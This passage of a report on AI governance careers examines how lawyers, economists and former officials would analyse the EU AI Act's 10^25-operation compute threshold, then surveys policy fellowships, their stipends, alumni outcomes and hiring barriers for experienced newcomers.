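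The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which updates parts of a law without passing a new one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but it had not committed to doing so. Erben and colleagues think such a threshold works best if it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

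**The economist** would ask who will try to stay below the threshold. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations can escape the presumption by cutting its training by about a tenth. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to cut its training by 72%, which would probably cost far more than compliance. The economist would expect some models to bunch just under the threshold and the largest developers not to cut their training to avoid it.

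The incentive also depends on the fine, which can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, but if it sees only a 5% chance of having to pay, the expected cost of that fine is €15 million.

**The former official** would ask where that 5% comes from. The Commission gained its powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission has to send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond.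 If tens of developers contest their classification at once, the unit will struggle to do much else. The official would also check when each model went on sale, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

An official could check a developer's figure as well. The European Commission gives a second formula that multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation in one of the Commission's examples, 3.6 × 10^25 operations would take about 20 million chip-hours. If a developer reported half that compute but had bills for 20 million chip-hours, the official could ask it to explain the difference.

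All three could still get the case badly wrong by missing a few technical facts:

- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The compute that went into training the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the 70-billion-parameter model could be much more capable than its 6.3 × 10^24 suggests.
- **Private synthetic data.** The compute used to generate training data that is not public does count, including data the developer throws away. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes text for the smaller one at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer keeps a tenth of it. The smaller model would cross the threshold once this text made up about 3% of its training data.
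- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These use only some of their parameters for each token, and the simple formula does not apply to them. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its compute would be about 3.6 × 10^24, below the line.
- **Compute spent after the main training run.** Further training by the same developer adds to the total, even after release. Compute that a model uses to reason while answering a question does not, although it can make the model much more capable. Erben and colleagues cite this as one reason why training compute has become a weaker guide to capability.

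Without these facts, the lawyer might advise the smaller model's developer that it does not have to notify anyone. The economist might assume that staying below the threshold always means building a weaker model, and the official might send inspectors to the wrong company.

### Which tasks need technical expertise?

Many tasks require only technical AI literacy. A lawyer can explain how to contest a classification, an economist can model the effect of a fine, and a former official can plan how 36 people should spend their time, all without being able to train a model. Reading the Defense Production Act or preparing a senator for a hearing doesn't require that skill either. But people doing this work do need to know that "training compute" can be counted in several ways, and to ask which one a developer used.

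Other tasks need a technical partner. A lawyer who drafts the definition of training compute has to know how developers might restructure their training to avoid it, and those methods change from year to year. An economist estimating the cost of staying below the compute threshold needs someone who knows how much capability developers can recover through distillation. It also takes both kinds of knowledge to judge whether benchmark results disprove the presumption and to decide which chip specifications an export rule should cover.

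People need technical expertise themselves to run a dangerous-capability test, check a developer's computing records for undeclared training or design a chip that can report how it is being used. They also need it for open-ended questions, such as the future of decentralised training, because a technical partner who answers only the question as written may answer the wrong question. A regulator with a whole unit can divide most other work between specialists, but a small think tank filling one post has more reason to look for someone with both technical expertise and a background in law, economics or policy.

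## How are newcomers trained, and do they find work afterwards?

Fellowships train newcomers mainly by giving them a real project and an experienced person to correct their work. Many fellows find jobs in the field, but nobody has measured how many would have found one without the fellowship.

### What fellows do

The IAPS fellowship for spring 2027 begins with two weeks in Washington. Fellows receive training on AI systems and policy problems, meet their supervisors, plan their projects and attend roundtables and briefings. For the next ten weeks they work on their projects with a mentor, in Washington, in London or from home. Each fellow also gets a weekly coaching session on careers and project management.

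Two weeks is too short to teach a lawyer much about machine learning, so most of the learning has to come from the project. On the research track, a fellow agrees on a question with a supervisor, then does the analysis and writing, aiming to produce something publishable. The applied track is partly for people from adjacent fields such as government, operations and grantmaking. IAPS presents it as a fast way to turn their existing skills into AI policy experience.

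For example, Bourcicot, the defence lawyer among the 2026 senior fellows, had more than two decades of experience in national security and technology policy, most recently as a senior Army official. At IAPS she worked with The Future Society, another AI policy organisation, on putting state AI safety laws into practice, and brought senior people together to develop verification tools. She presumably already knew how to run policy and convene officials, so she mostly needed the fellowship to teach her about AI governance and introduce her to people in the field. A 25-year-old law graduate would have much more to learn in the same 12 weeks.

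IAPS usually places fellows in work their supervisor is already doing, and accepts only a few independent proposals. GovAI's Washington fellows explore the field for two weeks, then choose their own topic with a supervisor's advice. IAPS's approach is safer for a newcomer, because someone who knows the field has already decided that the question is worth asking. Choosing a topic suits someone who brings a good question from their previous career. On GovAI's applied track in Britain, projects are proposed by partner organisations, which in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute.

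MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. In its report, MATS recommends placing governance trainees inside congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. It considers this far more valuable than an isolated policy project, because people learn political timing and how to get things through a bureaucracy mostly by practising them. Horizon comes closest to this design. Its fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, then find a host organisation, where they initially work full-time for six or 12 months. However, few of the MATS interviews were about governance, and former officials may already have these skills.

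Three months may also be too short. More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks. Some employers told MATS that they often cannot tell from a three-month project whether someone works well independently or only under close supervision.

### Shorter and part-time routes

GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* is free and takes five hours a week for 12 weeks, with three hours of reading and a two-hour evening discussion each week. It covers how developers build general-purpose AI, the chips and energy they need, and current federal and state proposals. Participants who want to list it on their résumé must attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or opinion piece, and pass an interview-based exam. A congressional aide can do all this without leaving their job, but the programme is only for people in government and think tanks, so an associate at a law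 firm cannot apply.

LawAI brought about 90 lawyers, law students and academics to Virginia for its *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* and paid for their travel, meals and accommodation. The event ran from the evening of 15 July to the morning of 18 July, so it had only two full days, although LawAI calls it a four-day event. That was enough time to hear talks on liability or the regulation of computing power and to meet possible mentors. Attendees could present a paper they had already written, but had little time to start a new one.

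Horizon's Career Accelerator is closer to a job-search service. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator*, a notice on a university careers site, describes nine months of remote support, including a mentor, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. The optional training takes up to five hours a week for four to six weeks, and the rest usually takes less than two hours a week.

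Participants can also ask for up to $100,000, for example to take a badly paid policy job or move to Washington, but few will receive close to that. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an early 2026 job advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, that it had approved 15 grants and aimed to serve 100 to 150 participants a year while distributing more than $1 million. At $1 million, the average would be about $7,000 to $10,000 per participant.

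### Is there an equivalent for economists?

Economists have few equivalents, and most of the support for them is for academic research. The closest is the AI and Society Fellowship from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which ran for three months in San Francisco in summer 2026. It was open to scholars in economics, law, international relations and related subjects, and did not require earlier research on AI. But applicants needed a research record and a proposal, and fellows were expected to produce the beginnings of something like a journal article, so it would not have suited an economist at a competition authority who wanted to move into policy work very well.

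Other programmes are even more academic. The payments company Stripe offered graduate students and early-career researchers at least $10,000 each to study the economics of AI, whatever their previous experience, according to Marginal Revolution's *Stripe economics of AI fellowship* (2025). The University of Chicago's *AI Fellows Spring 2026* offered a term's living expenses and up to $25,000 in research funds to economists who study AI and work. Larger sums go to people with a research plan or an established reputation. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* offers early-career economists and other social scientists up to $200,000 for experiments on AI in the workplace, and Google's *AI and economy researchers* lists established scholars who each receive $100,000.

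None of these programmes places economists in a ministry, a legislature or a policy think tank. A practising economist who wants that kind of work will probably have to compete for a general fellowship such as IAPS or GovAI.

### What does it cost to switch?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median US lawyer earned $159,670 a year in May 2025, and the median economist earned $124,720. The table compares these salaries with fellowship stipends before tax. The yearly rate is what the stipend would come to over 52 weeks, and the shortfall is how much less a fellow earns during the programme than they would at the median salary.

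| Programme | Stipend | Yearly rate | Shortfall, lawyer | Shortfall, economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS fellow | $18,000 for 12 weeks | $78,000 | $18,800 | $10,800 |
| IAPS senior fellow | $24,000 for 12 weeks | $104,000 | $12,800 | $4,800 |
| GovAI, Washington | $21,000 for 12 weeks | $91,000 | $15,800 | $7,800 |
| LawAI, US track | $20,000 for 10 weeks | $104,000 | $10,700 | Needs legal training |

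The table leaves out extra payments for location. IAPS adds $3,000 for fellows based in Washington or London. LawAI gives people who move to Washington $10,000, which would almost close the gap before tax, though much of it would go on rent.

How much pay an economist would lose by taking an ordinary IAPS fellowship depends on the employer. Economists in state government earn a median of $78,080 and would lose almost nothing, while federal economists earn a median of $144,680 and would lose about $15,400. IAPS has raised its stipends, which a Rutgers careers page lists as $15,000 and $22,000 for 2026.

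Two months without work after a fellowship would cost the median lawyer about $26,600, more than the shortfall during any fellowship in the table. Someone whose employer will hold their job open for three months takes a much smaller risk than someone who has to resign.

Joining Horizon costs mid-career people much less because it pays a salary. Binghamton University lists the 2027 rates as $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, who typically have 12 or more years' experience. The $130,000 rate is above the median pay for economists and about four-fifths of the median for lawyers. Fellows also receive a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits.

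### How many get in, and where do they go?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community that prepare people for governance work. It tentatively estimates that they produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 from technical research fellowships in 2026. Most of the governance programmes had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places unfilled.

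The reviewer suspects that these programmes could not find enough people who met their basic requirements. A shortage of suitable mentors could have the same effect. Either way, a rejected applicant did not necessarily lose a place to a stronger applicant. IAPS, GovAI and LawAI give no applicant numbers in their 2027 calls, so their acceptance rates are unknown.

Horizon publishes the clearest results. It says that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host organisation and that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. The alumni figure is better evidence of demand, because employers have to pay alumni, while host organisations do not have to pay fellows.

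A year earlier, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reported that 100% of alumni had gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate programmes. The description of the newer figure does not mention graduate study, so results may not have got worse.

Other programmes mostly name successful alumni. IAPS lists employers including the think tanks RAND and the Institute for Progress, but does not say what share of its fellows found such jobs. ERA, another AI safety fellowship, says in *Alumni outcomes* that it spotlights only some alumni.

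In the largest independent count, *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that about 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. That figure is not specific to governance, since a third of the fellows came from MATS and only 118 from GovAI and 12 from IAPS, which are governance programmes. Clay also worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety work, and calls the results directional.

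A more serious problem is that Clay found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimates that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. If they are a third, the share of all alumni who stayed in the field could be anywhere from 27%, if nobody else stayed, to 93%, if everybody else did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who left for other careers have less reason to mention the fellowship, so the true share is probably below Clay's 80%.

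### Would they have got there anyway?

Even a complete list of alumni could not show whether a fellowship helped people find work, because programmes choose able, motivated people who have often already started moving into the field. Most of the 2026 IAPS fellows, for example, had already worked on AI. If they get AI policy jobs, the fellowship may have helped them, or IAPS may have picked people who would have got those jobs anyway.

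A better method is to follow the people who almost got in. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* does this for more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service fellowships, none of them about AI. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, compared fellows with finalists who did not take part, using a method called difference-in-differences:

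effect = (F_after − F_before) − (N_after − N_before)

Suppose the share of fellows with a government job rises from 20% to 70%, while the share among the other finalists rises from 20% to 40%. The estimated effect of the fellowship is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points, though an alumni page would show only the 70%.

Those shares are invented, but the real estimate for the year after the fellowship was also 30 percentage points. The gap then shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were not clearly more likely to have a job at all. Finalists who missed out were more likely to go into universities, professional services or other private companies, so the fellowships seem to have changed where people worked.

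This makes it plausible that a fellowship can change a career, especially one like Horizon that places people in government. It is weaker evidence that a three-month research project at a think tank can do the same. The comparison also depends on the two groups otherwise having followed similar paths, which might be wrong if selectors are good at spotting people whose careers are about to advance anyway. GovAI and IAPS could run the same comparison with their own finalists, but until someone does, nobody knows whether their effect is closer to 30 points or to zero.

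### Experienced people who struggle to get hired

A 2026 interview study is less encouraging than the alumni pages. It draws on interviews with seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners, and with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields including law, policy, government and operations.

The interviewers found most of these professionals through responses to their own earlier article about hiring problems, which probably attracted people with a complaint. They also did not separate people who had succeeded from those still looking, and their study covers AI safety broadly, including jobs in communications and operations. The study can therefore show what goes wrong, but not how often it happens in governance.

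One senior professional applying for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests and then a work trial. Another reached a final interview with someone who had not seen their earlier submission. Nine candidates did not know which achievements employers cared about, and three organisations said they found outside credentials hard to interpret. For seven of the 18 candidates, carrying on no longer felt sustainable. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field.

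Former officials may face prejudice. One public health specialist with over 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people in AI safety that government staff are too rigid and rule-bound. Yet according to MATS, governance employers complain that candidates lack direct government experience.

Employers described receiving hundreds of applications for a single role, many written by AI. Some applicants could not discuss the experience on their résumés. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well. If this is common, employers are right not to hire on résumés alone, but they may also be rejecting good people before the work trial.

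A bad hire takes up time the organisation could have spent on somebody else, and supervisors are scarce, as MATS also found. Some employers in the interview study would rather leave a post empty than take that risk. This makes sense for a team with one overworked manager, but less so for an employer who believes the work is urgent and leaves the post open for months.

### Does hiring favour insiders?

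The most worrying evidence in the interview study comes from five people on the hiring side, who described screening for shared values with questions that measured familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they used the right vocabulary. A competition lawyer could answer all of these questions badly and still be the best person to write about competition law.

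Getting that familiarity takes time and money. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of courses, events and unpaid projects for two organisations, which did not lead to a paid contract. Marais is a web designer rather than a governance specialist, but a lawyer entering the field could face the same problem. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that nearly all entry programmes are for researchers, who therefore have an easier way to show employers that they share the field's values.

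The best defence of employers is that they know most about people they have worked with. MATS found that direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. The job also requires some knowledge of the field, since a grantmaker who has never heard of the main organisations will make poor grants.

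This justifies using references and testing what candidates know, but not asking which conferences they attended. Ben West, a hiring manager who replied to Marais, is sceptical of the common advice to write publicly and thinks candidates should demonstrate success at the work they want to do. He also says asking people he knows for referrals works well but keeps him from hiring outside his own circle.

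Fellowships can help with this, because they give an outsider a reference that employers in the field will trust. That only works if the fellowships admit outsiders, and Clay's data are fairly encouraging. Only 12.4% of the people he looked up had done another AI safety fellowship first. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn. Someone can also know the community well without having done a fellowship. Still, most of them do not seem to have spent years moving between programmes.

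Government jobs have different barriers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. A lawyer or former official may already have all three, and a Senate office is unlikely to care whether they have attended AI safety conferences.
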